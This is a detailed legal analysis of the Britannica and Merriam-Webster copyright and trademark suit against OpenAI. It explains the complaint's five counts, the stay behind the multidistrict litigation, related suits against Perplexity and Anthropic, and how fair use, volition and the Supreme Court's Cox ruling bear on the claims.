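# Britannica and Merriam-Webster v. OpenAI: the trademark, misattribution and output claims, and the remedies sought

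## The lawsuit, its five counts and where it stands

*Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. and Merriam-Webster, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc.* (No. 1:26-cv-2097) is a copyright and trademark lawsuit in the federal court for the Southern District of New York. Encyclopaedia Britannica and its subsidiary Merriam-Webster, the dictionary publisher, sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, on 13 March 2026. In their 44-page complaint, the publishers accuse OpenAI of copying nearly 100,000 of their online articles to train its models, the accusation that news reports emphasized. They also object to copying that they say happens when ChatGPT looks up information to answer a question, to infringement by ChatGPT's users, and to answers that attach the names Britannica and Merriam-Webster to text that ChatGPT invented or cut without notice.

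Both sides agreed to put the case on hold less than six weeks after the filing so that older lawsuits against OpenAI could go first. The court had not yet ruled on these accusations, so almost everything about the dispute is still allegation.

### Traffic, licences and OpenAI's reply

A search engine lists links, and the publisher earns advertising or subscription revenue when users click through, whereas ChatGPT gives the answer itself. In passages quoted in Piracy Monitor's *Encyclopedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster say OpenAI uses their content as clickbait*, the publishers describe a search engine as an intermediary that sends them readers, and accuse OpenAI of keeping those readers by summarising the publishers' own work. Angelo (2026), in *The dictionaries are suing OpenAI for ‘massive’ copyright infringement*, reported the accompanying forecast that lost revenue will leave less money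 for writers and editors, leading to fewer and poorer articles and then to further losses. The publishers would have to support this prediction with evidence. It matters legally because harm to the market for the original is one factor courts weigh in deciding whether unlicensed copying was fair.

The publishers say they tried to sell OpenAI a licence before suing. Courthouse News' *Reference giants launch copyright fight against OpenAI* reports that they allege an initial discussion in November 2024, after which an OpenAI representative rebuffed them and OpenAI kept copying their work while signing licensing deals with similar publishers. OpenAI's spokespeople did not address the talks in the remarks that reporters quoted. If the publishers' account is accurate, OpenAI knew by late 2024 that they expected payment.

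OpenAI's public answer so far is a short press statement. Claims Journal's *Encyclopedia Britannica Sues OpenAI Over AI Training* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that OpenAI's models "are trained on publicly available data and grounded in fair use". The spokesperson told other reporters that ChatGPT aids creativity, scientific discovery and medical research. Fair use is the doctrine in US copyright law that permits some copying without permission. The publishers already dispute that defense, arguing that ChatGPT repackages the meaning and expression of their articles and adds none of its own. Copyright fair use is not a defense to the trademark claim, which the spokesperson did not mention.

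### Copyright, trademark and how ChatGPT produces an answer

Copyright protects an author's wording and, to some extent, the selection and order of the material, but anyone may use the facts. A rival may report that Aaron Burr shot Alexander Hamilton in 1804, but it may not reprint Britannica's article about the duel without permission. The Copyright Act gives the owner exclusive rights, including the right to make copies (17 U.S.C. § 106(1)) and adaptations, which lawyers call derivative works (§ 106(2)).

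Trademark law protects the names and signs that identify a product's source. The publishers allege false designation of origin and dilution under section 43 (15 U.S.C. § 1125) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute. False designation of origin means using a name in a way likely to mislead people about who made, sponsored or approved something. Dilution means harming the distinctiveness or reputation of a famous name, whether or not anyone is confused.

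The more closely ChatGPT reproduces a Britannica article, the stronger the publishers' copyright claim, but their trademark claim is stronger when ChatGPT credits Britannica with an inaccurate version. An answer that copies Britannica's text exactly and names the source correctly may still infringe copyright, but it seems unlikely to mislead anyone.

The publishers challenge both of the ways ChatGPT can produce an answer. The first relies on what the model learned in training. Sidney Stein, the federal judge in charge of the case, summarised training in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), an opinion on a related suit by the media company Ziff Davis. He took the facts from Ziff Davis's allegations. OpenAI gathers articles, books and web pages, copies them into its storage and breaks the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model repeatedly guesses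 tokens that the training program hides from it, and its guesses improve. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights. The model can't open and read articles in its weights, but with the right prompt it can reproduce long stretches of its training text word for word, which researchers call memorization.

The other route is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a user asks a question, the system fetches documents that look relevant, for instance from the web, and adds their text to the model's input along with the question. The model bases its answer on that material. The answer the user sees is the output.

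Either way, the model composes its answer token by token, which is why it can write fluent but false statements. A hallucination is text that a language model makes up and presents as fact. A hallucinated paragraph about the Hamilton-Burr duel copies nothing from Britannica, but it affects Britannica when the output names Britannica as the source.

The publishers therefore allege that OpenAI copies their work during training, retrieval and output. OpenAI does the copying for training before a user types anything, so Piracy Monitor was wrong to write that all three happen with every user request.

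### The five counts

A count is a separate legal claim within a complaint. The publishers bring five.

| Count | What the publishers accuse OpenAI of | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Copying their works as inputs, both for training language models and for RAG systems | Copyright, 17 U.S.C. § 106(1) |
| 2 | Copying their works to create outputs in response to users' queries | Copyright, 17 U.S.C. § 106(2) |
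| 3 | Vicarious infringement: responsibility for other people's infringement because of OpenAI's control over it and profit from it | Copyright, rules made by courts |
| 4 | Contributory infringement: responsibility for OpenAI's own part in bringing about other people's infringement | Copyright, rules made by courts |
| 5 | False designation of origin and dilution of the publishers' trademarks | Trademark, 15 U.S.C. § 1125 |

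Counts 1 and 2 concern OpenAI's own copying. Counts 3 and 4 allege secondary liability, so they require an infringement by someone else, here a ChatGPT user. Retrieval has no separate count. The publishers include the fetching of their pages in count 1, along with training, and the resulting answers in count 2. A court could easily treat those acts differently, for instance by finding that training is fair use but a near-verbatim answer is not.

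Some published accounts of the complaint get the fifth count wrong. Piracy Monitor listed the counts with their statutes but introduced all five as copyright infringement, although the fifth cites § 1125, which is part of the Lanham Act. Courthouse News correctly reported four copyright counts and one trademark count, but described the trademark count only as dilution, omitting false designation of origin. The publishers could lose on one half of count 5 and win on the other, because dilution protects only famous names, while false designation of origin depends on whether people are likely to be misled, whether or not the name is famous.

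A more misleading version appears in AI Law Wiki's *Encyclopaedia Britannica v OpenAI Inc*, which bases the dilution claim on outputs that imitate the style and language of the two publishers. The paragraphs quoted in Reed Smith's *Citation frustration part II*, a law firm's note on the case, concern something else. In paragraph 68 the publishers allege that ChatGPT sometimes hallucinates and "wrongly attributes that text to Plaintiffs using Plaintiffs' trademarks". In paragraph 69 they turn to undisclosed omissions, meaning Britannica text that ChatGPT shows with parts missing or changed and no notice of it. Both allegations are about a name on a text. A chatbot that writes in an encyclopaedic tone and never mentions Britannica is, in the ordinary case, not using Britannica's trademark at all, and a claim against it would be far weaker than the one the publishers brought. (The wiki does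 mention falsely attributed hallucinations further down its page, as a separate question that the case raises.)

Reed Smith's lawyers point out that Count 5 also does not depend on proof that OpenAI copied anything protectable, and that it could reach a company whose training was fully licensed or was fair use. That seems right. If OpenAI had bought a licence in November 2024, Counts 1 and 2 would largely disappear, but the licence would not help a user who received an invented "Britannica" paragraph.

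### On hold behind the older cases

OpenAI faces many copyright suits, and the federal courts have gathered many of them before Judge Stein as multidistrict litigation (MDL) No. 25-md-3143, a procedure in which one judge handles the shared early stages of related cases. Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued when that litigation was well under way. At the time, the litigation tracker Chat GPT Is Eating the World counted 91 copyright suits against AI companies in the United States. It noted that the OpenAI cases were nearing the end of fact discovery, the phase in which the parties exchange documents and question witnesses, and called it very likely that the new case would join them and then stop.

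By early April 2026 Stein had ordered the publishers to "show cause", or explain in writing by 15 April, why he should not put their case on hold. He gave the same order to Gracenote, which had sued OpenAI three days before Britannica over a database describing television programmes and films, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Gracenote Accuses OpenAI of Infringing Media Database Copyrights* (2026).

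The two sides then agreed on a stay, and Stein approved it on 21 April. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein grants stay, putting on shelf copyright suits* (2026) reproduces the terms. All proceedings and deadlines stop until Stein resolves the summary judgment motions in the other active cases of the MDL. A judge can grant summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, when the facts that matter are not in real dispute. Within 30 days of those rulings, the parties must file a joint status report and propose how to proceed. Until then, any party can ask Stein to lift the stay for good cause.

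At the end of July 2026, the stay was the tracker's most recent entry on the case. Any later developments would appear on the court's docket.

It is not entirely clear whether the motions this case is waiting for address trademark at all. The stay covers the whole case, including count 5, and its wording ties the case to the motions without naming any legal issue. Stein was a little more specific in a suit by the California Newspapers Partnership, which also joined the litigation late. His show-cause order there, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), listed the four lawsuits whose summary judgment motions that case might wait for, including The New York Times's suit against Microsoft and OpenAI, but it didn't name any legal issues either.

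Some of the older cases include trademark claims. In the Ziff Davis opinion, Stein referred to his earlier decision in the New York Times litigation, which found that news publishers had alleged enough about the fame of their names to support a dilution claim. That does not mean that anyone has asked for summary judgment on dilution. Stein also kept nine newer OpenAI models, from o1 to GPT-5, out of the current phase of the Ziff Davis case, saying that adding them would delay a resolution of the "core copyright issues" in the MDL. His explanation suggests that summary judgment may not reach the trademark claims.

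A ruling on fair use would bear directly on count 1 and probably on count 2, but it would not resolve the question of false credit. Count 5 may well still be untested when the stay ends. This is more likely for false designation of origin than for dilution, since Ziff Davis, for example, sued only over dilution.

### Claims that are not in the complaint

Ziff Davis, which owns CNET, Mashable, IGN and more than 40 other media brands, brought nine claims against OpenAI, while Britannica brought five. Several of the extra claims could also have suited an encyclopaedia publisher. Judge Stein ruled on six of the nine on 15 December 2025, three months before Britannica sued, and his rulings give a fair basis for judging how the claims Britannica left out would have fared before him.

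The judge was deciding a motion to dismiss, a request to end a claim early. At that stage, a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would plausibly amount to a breach of the law. A dismissed claim has therefore failed even on the plaintiff's own version of events, but the plaintiff must still prove any claim that survives.

Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented its access controls. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work (17 U.S.C. § 1201(a)). Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI's crawler ignored the robots.txt files on its websites, which contain instructions for automated crawlers about where not to go. Stein reasoned that a robots.txt file no more controls access than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a crawler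 needs no password or process to get past it. He also reasoned that disregarding a request is not circumvention under the statute, which requires something like decryption or breaking in. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes this as the first such decision in AI copyright litigation.

The ruling has limits. Stein distinguished an older Pennsylvania case in which a robots.txt file actually stopped users from viewing archived pages through the Wayback Machine. A publisher with a working paywall would also have a different argument.

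Ziff Davis's claim for unjust enrichment, a state-law claim that a defendant has profited unfairly at the plaintiff's expense, also failed. Section 301 of the Copyright Act overrides a state-law claim if it concerns the kind of work that copyright covers and seeks to enforce a right equivalent to those in the Act. A claim can avoid this if it contains an extra element that makes it different in kind from a copyright claim. Ziff Davis argued that it was complaining about the use of its articles to build new technology, not their reproduction. Stein disagreed, finding that the core of the claim was still unauthorised use of copyrighted works and that other courts had been nearly uniform in rejecting such claims.

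Not every missing claim was weak. Ziff Davis also accused OpenAI of stripping its articles of copyright management information, such as the author's name, the title and the copyright notice. Its claims over removing that information (§ 1202(b)(1)) and distributing copies without it (§ 1202(b)(3)) both survived.

OpenAI's two main arguments against the distribution claim were that only Ziff Davis's own lawyers and experts had got ChatGPT to produce such copies, and that text on a user's screen is a display, not a distribution. Stein answered that if ChatGPT could produce the copies for Ziff Davis, it had plausibly produced them for others. On the second point, he relied partly on OpenAI's terms of use, which purport to transfer ownership of an output to the user, and partly on a sample of training data that OpenAI had published, which allegedly contained the full text of hundreds of Ziff Davis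 articles.

Ziff Davis claimed that its text appeared without its name. Britannica and Merriam-Webster make no such claim. Their closest is count 5, the trademark count, which is largely about their names appearing on text that is not theirs. Stein also let a dilution claim by Ziff Davis proceed, but for only one of its seven trademarks.

The publishers also bring no count for breach of contract or false advertising, and the Ziff Davis opinion settles neither issue. They allege that OpenAI broke Britannica's terms of service, which prohibit data mining and AI training without express written consent, as amNewYork reported in *Merriam Webster, Encyclopedia Britannica sue OpenAI for copyright infringement*. A contract claim would rest on state law, so it would face the same preemption test as unjust enrichment, and the publishers would have to show that the promise in the terms added something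 to what copyright already gives them. False advertising is a separate wrong under § 1125(a) that concerns misleading statements in commercial advertising or promotion. The publishers' complaint is about ChatGPT's answers, which are not obviously advertisements.

### The suits against Perplexity and Anthropic

OpenAI was the second AI company that Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued, after Perplexity, which sells an "answer engine" that searches the web and summarises what it finds. The publishers filed the *Britannica v. Perplexity Complaint* (Encyclopaedia Britannica, 2025) in the same Manhattan court on 10 September 2025, as No. 1:25-cv-7546. The Next Web (2026) described the copyright and trademark claims against OpenAI as following the framework of the earlier case. The trademark theory in the Perplexity case is much the same, based on false citations and attributions next to the publishers'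 brands.

ChatGPT differs from Perplexity, however, in a way that affects the argument. Reed Smith's *Citation frustration* ties the trademark misuse alleged against Perplexity to live retrieval and to how the product presents its results, with logos, source panels and summaries that imply accuracy or endorsement. ChatGPT can also answer from its weights alone, so when it attributes an invented passage to Britannica, there may be no retrieved page for the user to open and compare.

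Britannica filed the newest suit in federal court in Delaware on 4 December 2026, against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. According to Entangled Text's *Encyclopaedia Britannica sues Anthropic, saying Claude repeats its articles* (2026), the suit covers training, real-time retrieval and outputs, the same three kinds of copying as in the OpenAI case. Britannica cites near-verbatim text from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.7, and a web answer that it says copied a list about the Hamilton-Burr duel. It asks the court to order Anthropic to destroy any Claude models and training sets built with its nearly 100,000 articles. Entangled Text's summary describes only copying, so it is unclear whether Britannica has also brought a trademark claim.

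## Copying in retrieval and in answers, and liability for what users do

The publishers allege that ChatGPT's retrieval system pulls in Britannica's content in real time when a user asks a question (The Washington Times, 2026), and that ChatGPT's answers then repeat it.

OpenAI described its retrieval system in a brief of 4 September 2026, in which it asked Judge Stein for summary judgment against the New York Times and other news publishers. OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026) calls the feature Browse. The table shows how a system of this kind handles a question about the Hamilton-Burr duel and marks where a copy might exist under copyright law.

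| Step | What happens | Possible copy |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and index | Before anyone asks, a search engine downloads Britannica's page and stores it | The whole page, for as long as the index keeps it |
| Search | ChatGPT turns the question into a search query, adds context such as a place or date, and receives links with short snippets | The snippets |
| Fetch | ChatGPT requests the promising pages from their websites | The whole page, at least briefly |
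| Prompt | The system picks out an excerpt and gives it to the model with the question | The excerpt, at least briefly |
| Generate | The model composes its answer | Any protected wording or arrangement that the answer repeats |
| Display | The user sees the answer, with links to sources | The same text, on the screen and in the saved chat |

OpenAI may not make all of these copies. It says in its brief that the search results came from Microsoft's Bing, so Microsoft would have made the copy in the index. Britannica sued only OpenAI and its business units. OpenAI also says that in over 96% of the instances where the news publishers accuse Browse of copying, it received only a snippet from Bing and never requested the page. If the same is true of Britannica, the retrieval claim concerns far fewer full pages than the number of searches would suggest.

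How long a copy lasts may also matter. The Copyright Act counts something as a copy only if it is stable enough to last for "more than transitory duration". In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, found that television data held in a buffer for at most 1.2 seconds did not meet this requirement. Text in a model's input has to last at least until the model has written its answer, which usually takes longer than 1.2 seconds. How long OpenAI keeps the pages it fetches is a factual question for discovery.

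### Why a fair use win on training would not settle the matter

Courts judge fair use one use at a time. In *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled only on the use the photographer challenged, the licensing of a Warhol portrait to a magazine, and left other uses open. OpenAI similarly says in its brief that Browse involves copying "separate from the pretraining process", and adds in a footnote that a claim over any particular output would require its own infringement analysis. Stein could therefore find that training was fair and still send retrieval, or the answers, to trial.

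The case for fair use also differs at each stage. OpenAI defends training as a way to learn general patterns of language from an enormous body of text, which is far from the purpose of any one article. But ChatGPT fetches an article about the duel to answer a user's question, which is the same purpose Britannica published it for.

OpenAI answers that Browse reads pages only for their facts. It says that users never see the excerpts, that the model limits how many words from one source can appear in a response, and that the response links to its sources. It relies heavily on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), in which the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan whole books and show snippets to searchers. The court reasoned that if an author lost a sale because a snippet gave someone the single historical fact they wanted, that loss would generally concern something copyright doesn't protect.

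This is a serious problem for an encyclopaedia, because many people open Britannica to check a date or a name. If ChatGPT gives them the answer in its own words, Britannica loses a visit and perhaps some advertising revenue, but probably suffers no harm that copyright law recognises. Experts quoted in Law360's *News Orgs Need To Show AI Uses More Than Just Facts* described a similar difficulty for news organisations, which they said must show that chatbots use their prose or that AI is diluting the market for human journalism.

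Britannica is better placed than the newspapers in one respect, because an encyclopaedia article about a duel fought in 1804 doesn't go out of date as news does. OpenAI dismisses the articles in the news cases as out of date, since over 95% of the Times's asserted works appeared before OpenAI's founding in 2015, and two-thirds before 1981. OpenAI also cites an economist it hired, Avi Goldfarb, who found that people who started using ChatGPT did not visit the news publishers' websites less. His finding is weak evidence about a reference site, because its visitors tend to come with the kind of question ChatGPT answers.

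The news publishers also asked for summary judgment, arguing that AI answers substitute for their work. MLex's *News publishers move for judgment against Microsoft, OpenAI in US copyright case* (2026) reports that they quoted Microsoft's lead counsel as saying that chatbots "are actually designed to answer your question", whereas a search engine supplies links. The publishers may also find some support in a recent appeal over Westlaw, the legal research service. The Third Circuit, whose rulings do not bind New York courts, ruled against a start-up in that dispute, but Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes the court stressed that it was not deciding a generative AI case.

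OpenAI's fallback defence for retrieval is an implied licence, meaning permission that a court infers from the owner's conduct. OpenAI announced the name of its Browse crawler and explained how to block it through a site's robots.txt file. It argues that publishers who knew this and did not block the crawler had consented. In *Associated Press v. Meltwater* (2013), a judge in the same Manhattan court rejected an implied licence based on robots.txt. OpenAI replies that the defendant in that case offered no expert evidence about how the files work, and that OpenAI's separately named crawlers let a publisher permit one use and refuse another.

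Against Britannica, this defence would depend partly on whether and when Britannica blocked OpenAI's crawlers. Consent would be hard to infer after November 2024, when the publishers say they asked OpenAI to pay for a licence. Britannica's terms of service would also weaken the defence.

The news publishers dispute both defences in a 76-page brief of 23 October, which PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) describes. Stein had not ruled on the motions by 2 November, when Rijo (2026) reported on them in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*. The motions cover Browse as well as training, so Britannica could learn a good deal from his ruling about its retrieval claim, but less about particular answers.

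### A definition, two articles and a list

Some of the complaint's examples of copied answers are much stronger than others. In the best-known one, ChatGPT was asked "How does Merriam-Webster define plagiarize?" and allegedly replied with a definition identical to the dictionary's. According to Angelo, the publishers point out that they have registered the dictionary with the US Copyright Office.

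The "plagiarize" example may be the weakest of the three legally. There are only so many ways to define the word accurately, and courts give little or no protection to wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. One entry is also a tiny part of a dictionary, and the user had asked for Merriam-Webster's wording by name. The claim would be much stronger if the publishers could show that ChatGPT reproduces thousands of the dictionary's definitions.

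Britannica's "Education" and "Tourism" articles are a better basis for a copyright claim. Ticong (2026), in *Britannica Sues OpenAI, Alleging Copyright Misuse and Brand Harm*, reports that GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, allegedly produced near-verbatim text from both. Hardly anyone would write the same long passages independently. The Decoder's *Encyclopedia Britannica sues OpenAI for training on nearly 100,000 articles without permission* quotes the publishers as saying that GPT-4 has "memorized" much of their content and will output significant portions "on demand". The publishers are describing text that comes from the model's weights, so these examples do not show that retrieval leads to copied answers.

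OpenAI would presumably argue that such answers are very rare. In the news cases, its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations for the publishers' articles and found 24 instances of verbatim reproduction, or 0.00012%. The experts for the Times, the Daily News and Ziff Davis tried to force the models to reproduce articles, using over 250 million prompts and some model settings that ordinary users can't access. By OpenAI's account, they extracted parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works, and on average less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works.

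These figures come from one side and concern newspaper articles. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a reference article that other websites have copied could be reproduced more often. How rarely copying occurs matters more to fair use, and to how much harm the publishers suffered, than to whether a given answer infringes. A near-verbatim copy of "Tourism" may be an infringement even if only one user received it.

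The third example is a Britannica article titled "10 Things You Need to Know About the Hamilton-Burr Duel, According to *Hamilton*'s Burr". When a user gave ChatGPT that title, it allegedly returned the exact snippets of quotes that Britannica's editors had chosen, in the same order. It added that Britannica had fact-checked the article.

The quotes are presumably someone else's words, and the facts of the duel are free for anyone to use, so Britannica's claim rests on how it selected and arranged the material. In the leading case on this kind of copyright, *Feist Publications v. Rural Telephone Service* (1991), Feist had copied listings from a local telephone company's white pages, including four fictitious ones that the company had planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court still ruled for Feist, because names and numbers are facts, the effort of collecting them doesn't make them copyrightable,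 and listing every subscriber in alphabetical order involves no creativity.

The Court added that a compilation of facts can qualify for copyright if its author selected or arranged them with at least a little originality. This "thin" copyright, as lawyers call it, covers the selection and arrangement but not the facts, so a rival may reuse any of the facts if it selects and arranges them differently.

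Selecting ten quotes from everything people have said about the duel probably involves enough choice to pass this test. Thin protection generally requires a close match, which the publishers allege. This claim would fail if ChatGPT had listed ten other quotes or told the story of the duel in its own way. It might also be weaker if Britannica's list followed the order of events, since chronological order is about as obvious as alphabetical order.

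### When a summary infringes

Most answers are summaries rather than word-for-word copies or lists. Count 2 relies on § 106(2), the right to make adaptations, which under the Copyright Act include abridgments and condensations. In their separate suit against Perplexity, the same publishers complain of "summaries, or abridgements" as well as verbatim text (Encyclopaedia Britannica complaint). But an abridgment infringes only if it takes enough of the author's protected expression, a test called substantial similarity.

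New York judges have ruled both ways on AI summaries, depending on what was copied from the original. In April 2025 Judge Stein dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation, over ChatGPT's summaries of its articles. He held that works are not substantially similar when they share only "general or underlying facts and ideas". OpenAI now cites that ruling to defend both training and Browse.

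Six months later, Stein refused to dismiss a similar claim by book authors. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can’t Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reports that he relied on two outputs about George R.R. Martin's novels: a plot summary of *A Game of Thrones* and an outline of an imaginary sequel. Stein found that a reasonable jury could consider such outputs substantially similar to the books. A summary of a novel in new words can still take something that copyright protects, because the novelist invented the characters and events, whereas Britannica did not invent the duel.

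*Advance Local Media v. Cohere* falls between these two rulings and is perhaps the most useful to Britannica. A group of news publishers had sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company, partly over summaries that they said replaced their articles. Cohere argued that its summaries took only facts. In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon, who sits in the same court as Stein, refused to dismiss the claim. She found that the examples went well beyond reciting facts, because they lifted phrases and followed the organisation and style of the originals. (The ruling also covered trademark claims, which bear on Britannica's count 5.)

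The rulings for the authors and against Cohere only allowed claims to proceed, and a jury could still disagree. But they suggest what Britannica would have to show. A four-sentence answer that says who shot whom, where and why is likely to be lawful, but one that follows Britannica's article paragraph by paragraph and keeps many of its phrases may not be, even if no full sentence matches.

### Who makes the copy

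Perplexity has a different defence against the same publishers, arguing that the user makes the copy. Direct infringement requires what courts call volitional conduct, which means that the defendant, not a customer using its equipment, must have done the act that produced the copy.

The leading New York authority for the rule is again *Cartoon Network*. Cablevision, a cable television company, offered its customers a video recorder that stored programmes on hard disks at Cablevision's premises. When a customer chose a programme, Cablevision's machines recorded it automatically. The Second Circuit held that the customer, not Cablevision, made the recording. It compared Cablevision to a shop owner who charges people to use a photocopier.

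Perplexity made this argument on 3 November 2025 when it asked the court to dismiss the publishers' claim over its outputs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025). It also said the claim was based on "atypical usage", meaning ordinary customers do not write prompts like those in the complaint. Spencer West's *Is Perplexity's 'no volition' copyright strategy a clever legal shield* notes that most AI defendants have relied on fair use instead.

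Judge Jennifer Rochon is hearing the case. Law360's running list of coverage, *Encyclopaedia Britannica, Inc. et al v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, showed no ruling on the motion as of June 2026, and it is unclear whether she has ruled since. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026) reported that Perplexity has also made the same argument against those two newspapers, and Law360's *AI Co. Perplexity Moves To Trim CNN Infringement Suit* reported that it did so against CNN in August.

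The comparison with Cablevision seems only partly right. A Cablevision customer picked a particular programme and got exactly that programme, whereas someone who asks ChatGPT about tourism doesn't choose the sources or the wording. The system generates the searches and selects the pages, and the model writes the text. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) reports that the court similarly found it plausible that Perplexity was directly responsible because it set the parameters and ran the queries. That case was about circumventing access controls, so it is only an analogy.

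The publishers' examples hurt their case because they resemble the use of Cablevision's recorder more than most questions do. The user who asked how Merriam-Webster defines "plagiarize" named the source, and the user who typed the title of the duel article named the work. Vaguer questions would make it harder to blame the user, but they are less likely to produce text that closely matches Britannica's.

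The defence is weaker against the retrieval claim. Users do not ask ChatGPT to download a page from Britannica and put an excerpt in a model's input, and most probably don't know that this happens. In its motion, Perplexity challenges only the claim about outputs. In its September brief in the news cases, OpenAI relies on fair use and implied licence and does not argue volition, though it could still do so against Britannica.

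### Vicarious and contributory infringement

If the user makes the copy, OpenAI may still be liable under counts 3 and 4, but only if the user infringed. A student who asks for a definition and quotes it in an essay probably has a good fair use defence, in which case OpenAI would not be liable under those counts. Answers obtained by the publishers' own lawyers also provide weak support for these counts, since the publishers can hardly say that they infringed their own copyright. Stein's inference in the Ziff Davis case that other users had plausibly received such copies too may help the publishers.

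Beyond that, the two counts have different elements. A company is vicariously liable if it

- had the right and ability to supervise the infringing conduct, and
- had a direct financial interest in it.

A defendant can be vicariously liable for infringement it did not know about. In the classic case, *Shapiro, Bernstein v. H.L. Green* (1963), the Second Circuit held a chain of stores liable for bootleg records sold by a concession on its premises, because the chain could police the concession and took a percentage of its sales.

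Contributory liability depends on the defendant's state of mind. When Britannica sued, a plaintiff in New York had to show that the defendant

- knew or had reason to know of the infringement, and
- induced it, caused it or materially contributed to it.

In *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), Stein, in the Southern District of New York, had already refused to dismiss the news publishers' contributory infringement claims. He rejected OpenAI's argument about knowledge, finding it plausible that OpenAI and Microsoft knew or had reason to know that users were infringing, because there were many widely publicised examples of ChatGPT reproducing articles. Britannica's lawyers could reasonably have expected the same result.

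On 25 March 2026, twelve days after Britannica and Merriam-Webster filed suit, the Supreme Court narrowed contributory liability for copyright infringement in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury had awarded Sony and other music companies $1 billion because an internet provider kept serving customers it knew were pirating music. The Court held that a provider is contributorily liable for a user's infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). Continuing to serve customers known to infringe is no longer enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that intent can be shown in two ways: the provider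 induced the infringement, or its service is tailored to infringement.

AI companies soon used the *Cox* decision. According to Banner Witcoff's *The Supreme Court Clarifies Intent is the Touchstone for Contributory Copyright Liability*, both sides in a California case against the chipmaker NVIDIA notified the court of it within a day or so, and the judge ordered further briefing on NVIDIA's motion to dismiss. Another California judge had just let authors add a contributory claim to their case against Meta. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, expected *Cox* to test that claim.

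The consequences came fastest in Stein's court, where OpenAI argued on 11 June that *Cox* barred the contributory claim of four news companies (Clough, 2026, *OpenAI Says High Court Curbed Some News Org IP Claims*). In its *Response and Motion for Leave to File Third Amended Complaint* (2026), The New York Times accepted that the standard had changed and asked for permission to amend its complaint.

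On 6 August Stein dismissed with prejudice the news publishers' claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had materially contributed to infringement by users, so the publishers cannot bring them again. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) quotes his orders, in which he noted that the publishers had agreed to exactly what OpenAI wanted. Ziff Davis gave up its claim too. Stein has therefore not had to decide how *Cox* applies to a chatbot. The plaintiffs with the most developed cases against OpenAI evidently did not think this theory worth defending.

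Count 4 is still pending because the case was stayed before anyone could challenge it. If it rests on knowledge and material contribution, as the news publishers' claims did, it will almost certainly fail. To save it, Britannica would have to allege that OpenAI encouraged users to infringe or built ChatGPT for that purpose. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026) suggests looking for evidence in product design, marketing and internal communications, but predicts that the standard will be difficult to meet for general-purpose technology. ChatGPT has many lawful uses, and OpenAI says it trains its models to refuse requests for verbatim articles.

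Britannica at least has time to try, because its case has barely begun. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that Stein refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft because they asked too late in the litigation. Stein also dismissed without prejudice the part of Ziff Davis's contributory claim that was already on hold, which concerned newer models, so Ziff Davis is free to bring it again.

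*Cox* did not change the test for vicarious liability, so count 3 is stronger. According to Cooley's *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026), the Fourth Circuit had already rejected Sony's vicarious claim on the ground that Cox did not profit directly from its customers' piracy, and the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case. The Fourth Circuit's view does not bind Stein, but he may well find it persuasive.

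The publishers should be able to show control. OpenAI runs the model on its own computers and can change what the model refuses to output, and the safeguards it cites to show good faith are also evidence that it can supervise what users obtain. Financial benefit will be much harder to show. A ChatGPT subscriber generally pays the same fee whether or not any answer copies Britannica, much as Cox's customers paid the same for internet access whether or not they pirated music. The publishers call the copied content clickbait that helps sell subscriptions, but they would need evidence that infringing answers, not just useful ones, attract customers, which will be difficult to find if such answers are as rare as OpenAI says.

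Britannica sued several OpenAI companies, and it might also use Count 3 to hold a parent company liable for a subsidiary's copying. A parent can be vicariously liable for copying by a subsidiary that it controls and profits from. That claim would not depend on what any user did.

*Cox* also makes the dispute over volition more important, because it greatly narrowed contributory liability. When the Second Circuit ruled for Cablevision in 2008, it could point out that contributory liability remained available against companies that help their customers infringe. If a court now decides that the user makes the copy, count 2 fails as well, and the publishers' claim over ChatGPT's answers would depend largely on proving that OpenAI profits directly from its users' infringement.

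## How ChatGPT can credit Britannica with text it never published

The publishers allege that ChatGPT puts their names on invented text, but the published accounts of the complaint give no example. Courthouse News, The Decoder and Ticong report the accusation, and Reed Smith's lawyers quote the paragraph that makes it, but none of them gives the user's question and the false text that ChatGPT credited to the publishers. The complaint or its exhibits may still contain an example, though it would be odd for all of these accounts to omit it.

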